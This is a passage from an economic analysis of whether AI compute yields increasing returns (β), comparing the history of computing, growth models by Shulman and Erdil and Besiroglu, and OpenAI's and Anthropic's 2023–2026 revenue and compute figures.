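| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; information equipment's share of equipment; software's share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labor productivity and energy use; two measures of how much of an industry's output is due to capital along the whole supply chain |

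The strong ratings are less impressive than they look, because the lab compares each indicator with the level its earlier trend had reached in 2010. An indicator that has only kept rising at its old pace can therefore count as strong evidence. Both indicators in the top row continue trends that started before modern AI.

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab, is more optimistic about productivity. He estimated that it grew by about 2.7% in the United States in 2025, compared with 1.4% a year over the previous decade, according to Fortune (2026). His estimate followed a revision of the official job figures, which cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 while output kept growing well. Nordhaus's first test is meant to detect this kind of rise in productivity growth. However, the estimate covers only one year, and the lab's update five months later showed no break in labor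 productivity.

### Shulman's comparison with labor

Carl Shulman accepts the history of computing and offers an explanation for it. He tells 80,000 Hours that people now use billions of times as much arithmetic as human computers once supplied, but it doesn't earn billions of times their wages because the other things the economy needs did not grow with it. Computers could do only a small part of the economy's work, whereas doubling the population adds more of every kind of work at once.

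Shulman expects AI that can replace a worker to behave like a larger population. In his interview with Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, he says that someone with twice as many computers can run two copies of the AI, and the copies can do different jobs. ENIAC could not switch to selling insurance or designing aircraft once the Army had enough firing tables. An AI worker that could do those jobs would move to whichever was most valuable, so the value of its time would fall only as fast as the value of work in general.

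Shulman also explains why the data show so little so far. He estimates that an H100 chip may do about as much computation as a human brain. On that estimate, adding 10 million of them to a world of 8 billion people would increase the total computation done by brains and chips by about 0.1%. Earlier computers were closer to the brains of ants or worms, and nobody would expect doubling their number to double the economy.

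If Shulman is right, Nordhaus's tests would have come out much the same in 2015 whether or not a singularity was coming. That makes them weaker evidence against one, but the past can't confirm Shulman's view either. Clear evidence for it would appear in economic data only once AI workers were numerous compared with people.

Diminishing returns within a task weaken this argument less than they seem to. Shulman agrees that a trillionfold larger economy might extend weather forecasts by only about a week. But a bakery can open a second shop without a better forecast, and a second AI worker no smarter than the first can run it.

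His estimates of what such workers would earn are easier to question. An AI that worked every hour of the year at $100 an hour would earn $876,000, about 29 times the price of an H100. Shulman says he is using today's wages, but those reflect today's supply of skilled people and would fall if billions of AI workers competed for the same work. Pricing a trillion clerks at $1.65 an hour gave a similarly absurd result in the third section. The first AI workers to replace people would be very valuable, but β depends on how much value the billionth adds.

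Shulman also cites research on a period when the computing power a dollar could buy grew a millionfold while the research effort behind it grew 18-fold, or almost five doublings of computing power for each doubling of research effort. He argues that if AI did the research, each improvement in chips would supply far more new researchers than the next improvement required. In the reinvestment calculation, g would then rise over time, so growth could speed up even with a β below 1. Shulman thinks the ratio is somewhat less favorable now that Moore's law is slowing, and adds that other inputs could eventually become bottlenecks.

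### Copying existing work and doing new work

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, turn the comparison with labor into a growth model. In its simplest form, technology does not improve at all, and output is

Y = A · L^0.7 · K^0.3

where L is the number of workers, human or AI, and K is all other capital. If AI workers do most of the work, doubling them raises output by 62%, so β is 0.7. If the economy also doubles its buildings and machines, output doubles and β is effectively 1. The gap between 0.7 and 1 is Shulman's "time for capital adjustments".

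The economy can buy more AI workers with what it produces. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that it would grow by more than 30% a year, their definition of explosive growth, if

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that goes into investment. They put the cost at about $15,000, based on the price of an H100 and an estimate that the brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second. The economy then has to invest 20% of its output, which is an ordinary rate for a rich country. Since chip prices are constant in the model, all of this growth comes from reinvestment.

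The result depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker. If a brain does 10¹⁶ operations a second, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Three years of improvement at 49% a year would cut that cost to about $45,000 and the required investment to 43% of output. In the original calculation, the same improvement would cut the cost to about $4,500 and the required investment to 9%. Chips also wear out or become obsolete, and losing 30% of them a year would raise the required investment in the original calculation from 20% to 40%. The model assumes that heavy demand doesn't make chips more expensive, and it leaves out the cost of robots for physical work.

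Erdil and Besiroglu raise the most important objection themselves. A country with twice as many people can produce twice as much by providing more of the same kinds of houses and haircuts, because twice as many people want them. Income per person stays the same. AI workers do not need houses or haircuts, so the additional output has to go to the same number of people. To keep growing, the economy would have to give each person much more of the existing goods and services, or provide new kinds.

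They reply that the economy could grow a lot without new inventions. Even in rich countries, most people live far below the standard of the wealthiest. Bringing everyone up to that standard would raise output by orders of magnitude, if there were enough land and materials. They still think the objection has some force, and that explosive growth would be significantly harder to reach if AI could not speed up research.

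The objection weakens the comparison between AI and population growth more than their reply suggests. Economists observe that more workers produce proportionally more, but those workers are also customers. The history of computing is closer to the AI case in this respect, since computers added as much arithmetic as a trillion clerks could do but added no new customers. A family that can already afford a private tutor, a cook and a doctor on call may value the next thousand hours of such work much less than the first. This is a reason to expect β to be below 1 even for AI that can do everything a person can, though not as low as 0.15.

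Research could have the opposite effect, because everyone can use a new idea at the same time. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of the returns to research that implies growth will accelerate if the combined exponent on the inputs that investment can increase is above 0.68. They give about even odds that widespread automation followed by explosive growth will happen this century.

### What other models imply for β

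Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model that lets users choose their own assumptions about AI. It converts compute into "digital workers":

digital workers on a task = compute used for the task / compute needed to match one person

AI can do some of the tasks, people do the rest, and the tasks are complements. From this, one can calculate how much output rises when compute increases and the rest of the economy stays the same.

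The table does this with the exponent of 0.7 for labor and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of one half. It assumes that all tasks need the same amount of compute and that people can move freely to the tasks AI can't do, which is GATE's default. The numbers are values of β for total output.

| Share of tasks AI can do | 10 digital workers per person | 100 per person | 1,000 per person |
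|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 90% | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 99% | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

AI that can do nine tenths of all tasks resembles labor at first, but by the time there are 1,000 digital workers per person, its β is lower than it was for twentieth-century computing. β stays high only if AI can do almost everything. In that case, if other capital grows along with output, β rises to about 1, and the economy can grow indefinitely by building more of itself, unless land or another fixed resource limits growth.

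In GATE, more compute also allows larger training runs, which let AI do more tasks. The economy would then move down the table as well as to the right, and the effective β would be higher than any single row implies. How quickly this happens depends on how much more compute AI is assumed to need to go from doing the first important tasks to doing all of them. GATE treats this amount as highly uncertain and lets users vary it.

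Total output can also rise while the earnings of compute fall. Suppose AI can do 90% of tasks and the number of digital workers doubles from 100 to 200 per person. Output rises by 19%, but if each unit of compute is paid what the last unit adds, compute's earnings fall by 23% because the bottleneck tasks take a larger share of income. GATE avoids this problem by having a single planner invest on behalf of the whole economy. If a company had to buy its next chips with the revenue from its current ones, the loop would stop much sooner.

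Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, model the AI industry instead of the whole economy. AI companies produce new capability from compute, C, and data, D:

new capability = A · [α · C^ϱ + (1 − α) · D^ϱ]^(γ/ϱ)

where ϱ is −0.2 and γ is above 1. When both inputs double, capability more than doubles, so β is above 1. When only compute grows, capability approaches a ceiling set by the data. If the two inputs start with equal weight and γ is only slightly above 1, β starts at about 0.5 and falls to about 0.2 after a thousandfold increase in compute. One model therefore implies a β above 1 or one close to the historical value, depending on whether data can keep up.

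Zhang and Zhang also expect spending on compute to rise as AI gets cheaper, because developers respond by building systems that reason for longer and use more tools. Their simulation produces the same result, but it contains the same mechanisms as the theory, so it isn't independent evidence. In their model, customers care how good an AI system is compared with its rivals. A company that doubles its compute may therefore take a lot of revenue from its competitors, while the industry's total revenue grows much less. This makes one company's returns a poor estimate of β for AI compute as a whole.

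### Where the two sides disagree

The first disagreement is about whether AI compute will replace workers or only help them, and payroll data don't settle it yet. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, compared US industries through the first quarter of 2026 and found no relation between an industry's exposure to language models and the number of jobs that its existing or new firms created or cut. Their model predicts this result when companies adopt AI gradually, but they note that it would also appear if AI had no effect on employment.

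People who agree that AI will do most jobs can still disagree about the remaining bottlenecks. In the previous section's calculation, people stayed in their old jobs, and making 17 of 20 equal tasks unlimited raised output 6.7-fold. If everyone moved to the other three tasks, output would rise 44-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that workers move in this way when they calculate that automating 90% of tasks could raise output a hundredfold. If workers didn't move, the gain would be tenfold.

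Either gain would be extraordinary, but it would happen only once. After AI has done all it can for the automated tasks, more compute adds nothing until AI can take over another task. Partial automation could therefore produce a boom and still leave β near zero afterward. When Erdil and Besiroglu wrote, the world also had too little hardware for such a boom. They estimated that all the world's computers could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

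Checking AI's work can be a bottleneck too. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a firm gives a task to AI if

cost of compute + wage × hours of human review < wage × hours to do the task by hand

If reviewing and correcting a result takes a tenth as long as producing it by hand, people can complete at most ten times as much work as before, however cheap compute becomes. To get past that limit, AI would have to make fewer mistakes or people would have to stop checking.

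Another difference is that the historical β is based on operations, whereas Shulman's argument is about jobs done. An AI agent that succeeds on its tenth attempt uses about ten times as many operations as one that succeeds on its first, but it delivers the same result. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for the same result.

This can distort estimates of β for AI. Suppose an AI company triples both its compute and its revenue in a year, so that β appears to be 1. If better algorithms also tripled the work it got from each operation, the company completed nine times as much work for three times the revenue, and the exponent for completed work is one half. If customers pay for completed work, doubling the chips without improving the algorithms would raise revenue by 41%, rather than the 100% that a β of 1 implies.

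## What AI compute has earned so far

At the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025, OpenAI was earning about $10 a year per watt of data center capacity. Newer chips did more operations per watt, so its revenue per operation fell by about two fifths over those two years, while Anthropic's rose in 2025. The two companies' combined revenue grew almost as fast as their compute in 2025, which gives a β of nearly 1, compared with 0.15 for computers between 1950 and 2005. However, better models and new customers also raised revenue, and allowing for them could bring β down to the historical range.

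### Revenue and compute since 2023

In January 2026, OpenAI's chief financial officer listed the company's power capacity and revenue for three years in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), and wrote that revenue "directly tracks available compute". The table adds Anthropic, newer figures, and estimates of computing speed, expressed as the number of H100 chips that would have the same combined top speed.

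| | Annualized revenue | Compute spending | Power | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2023 | $2 billion | | 0.2 GW | 100,000 |
| OpenAI, end of 2024 | $6 billion | $6.8 billion | 0.6 GW | 384,000 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | $20 billion | $16.3 billion | 1.9 GW | 1.74 million |
| OpenAI, end of 2026 (projected) | $50 billion | $50 billion | 5 GW | 7 million |
| Anthropic, end of 2023 | $0.1 billion | $0.4 billion | | |
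| Anthropic, end of 2024 | $1 billion | $2.5 billion | | 209,000 |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | $9 billion | $6.8 billion | 1.4 GW | 1.19 million |
| Anthropic, July 2026 (partly estimated) | $65 billion | $39 billion | 2.9 GW | 2.7 million |
| Generative AI worldwide, June 2026 | $175 billion | | | 32 million |

Anthropic's revenue and the worldwide figure come from *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Most of the spending and chip estimates through 2025 come from *AI Chip Users Documentation* (Epoch AI, 2026). The 1.4 GW estimate for Anthropic is less reliable than OpenAI's numbers about itself, because it comes from OpenAI's memo to its investors about a rival.

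The 2026 rows are rougher. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026), and the table holds it at that level. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Epoch AI expects each company's computing power to grow about fourfold during the year. Anthropic's figures for July are based on an assumption of steady growth toward 5 GW and four times as many H100 equivalents by December. Its spending is four times the third-quarter amount.

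Annualized revenue is an informal measure. A company takes its revenue for a recent quarter, month or even a single day and scales it up to a full year. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI calculates its annualized revenue by adding its income from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products.

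In the worldwide row, the 32 million chips include many that Meta and Google use to choose advertisements and posts, but the $175 billion leaves out what those chips earn. OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the rest of the market. China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as those two combined, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

### Revenue per dollar, per watt and per operation

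The next table shows revenue divided by each measure of compute. The first column uses revenue and spending for the whole year, with revenue estimated from the annualized figures where necessary. Anthropic's 2026 ratio covers January to September.

| | Revenue per dollar of compute | Revenue per watt | Revenue per H100 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | | $10.00 | $20,000 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $0.54 | $10.00 | $15,600 |
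| OpenAI, 2025 | $0.71 | $10.50 | $11,500 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | $0.74 | $10.00 | $7,000 |
| Anthropic, 2024 | $0.16 | | $4,800 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $0.66 | $6.40 | $7,600 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | $1.76 | $22 | $24,000 |

OpenAI's revenue per dollar rose, its revenue per watt hardly changed, and its revenue per operation fell. All three are consistent, because

revenue per operation = revenue per watt / operations per watt

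revenue per dollar = revenue per watt / cost per watt

OpenAI had the equivalent of about 500 H100s per megawatt in 2023 and 916 in 2025, so it earned the same $10 a year per watt from almost twice as many operations. It paid about $19 for a year's use of each watt in 2024 and $14.50 in 2025, so each dollar it spent on compute brought in more revenue.

An H100 running at full speed for a year does about 6 × 10²² operations. At that rate, OpenAI's revenue per quintillion operations (10¹⁸) fell from about 32 cents in 2023 to 18 cents in 2025. The chips actually run well below full speed, so revenue per operation performed was several times higher. The 2025 estimate is also uncertain, because Epoch AI's 90% range for OpenAI's computing power runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100 equivalents. At the low end, revenue per chip would have been about the same as in 2024.

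These ratios can change quickly. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Two quarters later, it earned $2.08. In the third quarter of 2026 the figure fell to $1.72, which Anthropic blamed mainly on $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute, according to Sacra. Revenue rose by $5.2 billion from the previous quarter and compute spending rose by $4.3 billion, so each additional dollar of compute came with only $1.22 of additional revenue.

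### How the two companies count cloud sales

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and the two developers record these sales differently. Suppose a customer buys $100 worth of Anthropic's Claude through Amazon, and running it costs $40. Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and the $40 as a compute cost. It then gives Amazon a share of the $60 profit, reportedly around half, or about $30. Before 2026, OpenAI would have counted only $20 of a $100 sale through Microsoft as revenue, and none of the compute cost. Since April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of Microsoft's sales.

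This makes Anthropic's revenue look larger, but it explains little of the gap between the companies. Epoch AI estimates that cloud partners sold roughly $1 billion worth of Claude in 2025 and that these sales used about 10% of Anthropic's compute. By OpenAI's method, Anthropic's 2025 revenue would have been about $3.7 billion instead of $4.5 billion and its compute a tenth smaller, so its revenue per operation would have been only about 9% lower.

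### The claim of $50 million per megawatt

Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a figure for Anthropic that is more than twice the $22 million in the table. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, recorded in 2026, he says that compute costs $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt and that Anthropic's revenue "has gone as high as $50 million per megawatt".

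The two figures probably describe different things. Dylan Patel goes on to mention spending $10 on inference capacity and getting $50 of revenue. Inference means running finished models for users, but AI companies also use a lot of compute for research and training. At $50 million per megawatt, Anthropic would have needed 1.3 GW, about 45% of its estimated capacity in July, to earn $65 billion. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $2.7 billion (40%) of its $6.8 billion compute budget on inference in 2025. So $50 million per megawatt is plausible for inference alone, but it would be wrong to multiply it by all of Anthropic's capacity. Later in the conversation, the host uses $100 billion per gigawatt ($100 million per megawatt), double Dylan Patel's highest figure.

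The claim also does not mean that another megawatt would earn $50 million. Customers pay for the model as well as the chips it runs on, and their payments have to cover the cost of training the model. Tunguz points out that Anthropic's operating margin was about 5% in its first profitable quarter, compared with the 70% to 80% that the megawatt figures imply.

### What a chip rents for

The rent for a particular chip is better evidence of marginal value because it doesn't include payment for the model. A one-year rental of an H100 cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024, according to Epoch AI. By August 2025, a SemiAnalysis survey put the price at $1.30, although this appears to be for three-year contracts, which are cheaper. Until then, the H100 was losing value much as older computers had.

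Then rents rose. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in early 2026 that H100 rents had risen by 40%, and described a rush for GPUs driven by demand for Anthropic's models, open models and new AI companies. Rent for the newer B200 rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later, according to Tunguz. H100 prices were still rising between August and October, when the cloud company Runpod raised its list price from $3.29 to $3.99 an hour and Amazon raised one of its prepaid rates from $5.19 to $5.97, according to IntuitionLabs.

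In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median hourly price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Over the same period, the median rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips from 2020–2023 but fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for older ones. Some of the increase for the newest group may reflect month-to-month changes in which models were listed.

These increases are unusual when supply is growing so fast. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the elasticity of demand were 1.2 and nothing else had changed, that growth would have cut the rent for a given chip by 55%. For rents to rise by 30% instead, the size of the market (A in the demand formula) had to grow about 3.6-fold. With a higher elasticity, the extra supply would have lowered rents less, but they would still have fallen if demand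 had not grown.

Dylan Patel argues that even people without a leading model can rent recent Nvidia chips, download an open Chinese model and sell access to it for enough to cover the rent. If so, the price reflects what many buyers could earn. The price also reflects a shortage. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reported that even record investment wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes the expensive short-term compute as something Anthropic buys when demand exceeds its long-term capacity.

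Building costs suggest that rents could fall again. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If the building cost is spread over five years, ignoring interest, the total is about $8.5 million a year per megawatt, less than the $10 million to $15 million Dylan Patel gives for rent. Owners therefore have a reason to keep building until the difference shrinks, although chip factories take years to expand.

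### Cheaper tokens and heavier use

AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. In September 2026, Anthropic's most capable models cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic also canceled a planned price increase for its cheaper Sonnet 5, leaving it at $2 for input and $10 for output. Competition lowers the price of a given level of ability much faster. For example, GLM-5.3-Flash matched Claude Opus 4.8 on a general index of ability at a 90% to 97% lower cost, according to Tunguz.

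However, cheaper tokens don't always lower the cost of a finished task. PitchBook (2026) estimates that a typical business task costs about $2.56 with Opus 4.8, but $5.83 with the model that had the lowest token price in its comparison. A model that often fails has to retry, and people spend time dealing with its mistakes.

Axios attributes the rise in total spending on compute to the Jevons effect. The size of the response to lower prices can be estimated from the fall in the price of a given benchmark score, which Gundlach and colleagues put at five- to tenfold a year. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue grew from $6.5 billion to $30 billion in 2025, or 4.6-fold. If the same price decline applied to everything they sold, customers bought 23 to 46 times as much AI work, adjusted for quality. This gives

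β = ln(4.6) / ln(23) = 0.49

at the lower rate of price decline and 0.40 at the higher one. So revenue rose by about a third for each doubling of work sold. Many customers buy the newest model at a fairly steady price instead of last year's model at a discount, so the true increase in the amount of work is hard to pin down.

### An estimate of β

The same formula gives β for operations. The first three rows of the table use Epoch AI's estimates of computing power at the end of each year, and the last two rely on the expected fourfold growth in 2026.

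| | Growth in revenue | Growth in computing power | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023–2025 | 10 times | 17 times | 0.81 |
| Anthropic, 2024–2025 | 9 times | 5.7 times | 1.26 |
| Both, 2024–2025 | 4.6 times | 4.9 times | 0.96 |
| OpenAI, 2025–2026 | 2.5 times | 4 times | 0.66 |
| Both, 2025–2026 | 3.9 times | 4 times | 0.98 |

Friar's comparison uses electrical power instead, which grew 9.5-fold from 2023 to 2025 and gives OpenAI a β of 1.02. Power is the wrong unit for comparison with the history of computing because it leaves out improvements in the chips. OpenAI's β for 2025 also depends on how Epoch AI estimates the company's computing power. The estimate from electricity capacity is 384,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024, which gives a β of 0.80. The estimate from cloud spending is 506,000, which gives a β of 1.02.

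Competition also affects a single company's revenue, which makes the effect of compute harder to isolate. OpenAI's annualized revenue stayed at around $50 billion through October and November 2026, about 20% below its internal target. If its computing power was growing fourfold a year, it grew about 26% in those two months while revenue stayed flat. Forlini reports that the poor reception of GPT-6.2 was at least partly to blame, and that Google's latest model was gaining market share. Anthropic had a similar problem in the third quarter, when its revenue growth slowed to 45%, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Combining the two companies' revenues removes the effect of customers switching between them, but not the effect of customers they win from Google and others.

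### Why the estimate could be wrong

Even the combined figure is a poor measure of what more compute earns by itself, because so much else changed at the same time.

| Source of error | Effect on the estimate of β |
|---|---|
| Better models and algorithms | Too high |
| Customers still adopting AI | Too high |
| Compute budgets that follow revenue | Too high if the true β is low |
| New chips' advantages that operations per second don't capture | Too high |
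| Anthropic's method of counting cloud sales | Slightly too high |
| A growing share of compute used for research | Too low |
| Compute bought with investors' money before it earns anything | Too low |
| Prices held down to attract users | Either direction |

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms triple the work that the same computing power can do each year. If the two companies gained that much in 2025, their computing power, which grew 4.9-fold, could do almost 15 times as much work. That would lower β from 0.96 to 0.57, close to the estimate from token prices.

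Accounting for adoption could lower the estimate of β much further. You and Bye expect that revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, because more people and companies would start using them. Nobody knows how much of the growth in 2025 came from adoption. If adoption alone would have doubled revenue, β falls to 0.31. If it would have tripled revenue, β falls to 0.16, about the same as in the history of computing.

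Causation also runs from revenue to compute. Suppose OpenAI always spent the same share of its revenue on compute, and operations got cheaper by a third each year. When its revenue grew 3.3-fold in 2025, it would have bought about five times as much computing power. Its β would then have measured 0.75, close to the 0.80 observed, even if the new chips had earned nothing. A better test would use a change in compute unrelated to demand, such as one caused by a fire at a data center or a delayed delivery of chips.

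The type of work matters as well as the number of operations. Epoch AI finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If the two companies' useful capacity outgrew their computing power by the same margin, their β for 2025 would be 0.71 before adjusting for algorithms or adoption.

Research spending shifts the estimate in the opposite direction. About half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 went to research and development, which may bring in revenue only later. Dylan Patel says that AI companies are now moving compute from inference to research. If OpenAI's share for inference fell from a half to a third in 2026, a fourfold increase in total compute would give customers only 2.7 times as much, and β for the compute serving customers would be 0.93 instead of 0.66. Some research use is valuable without producing any revenue.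 According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month.

Investors cover the shortfall when compute costs more than it earns. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, and Landymore reports that the company had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter. Such funding lowers the estimate of β if companies get the chips before they get the customers. Low prices and free access can raise or lower revenue, depending on how many more people use the products and later pay for them. Revenue also leaves out consumer surplus. Dylan Patel thinks users get most of the value of AI models, and cites trading firms that earn far more from the models than they pay for them.

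Computers also had a higher β when they were new. US spending on computers grew about 24-fold after inflation between 1955 and 1965, according to Gordon's figures. The median price of a computation in Nordhaus's series fell 23-fold between the 1950s and the 1960s, so the quantity of computation bought grew roughly 560-fold. That puts β at about 0.5 for the decade when most companies bought their first computer, more than three times its 1950–2005 average.
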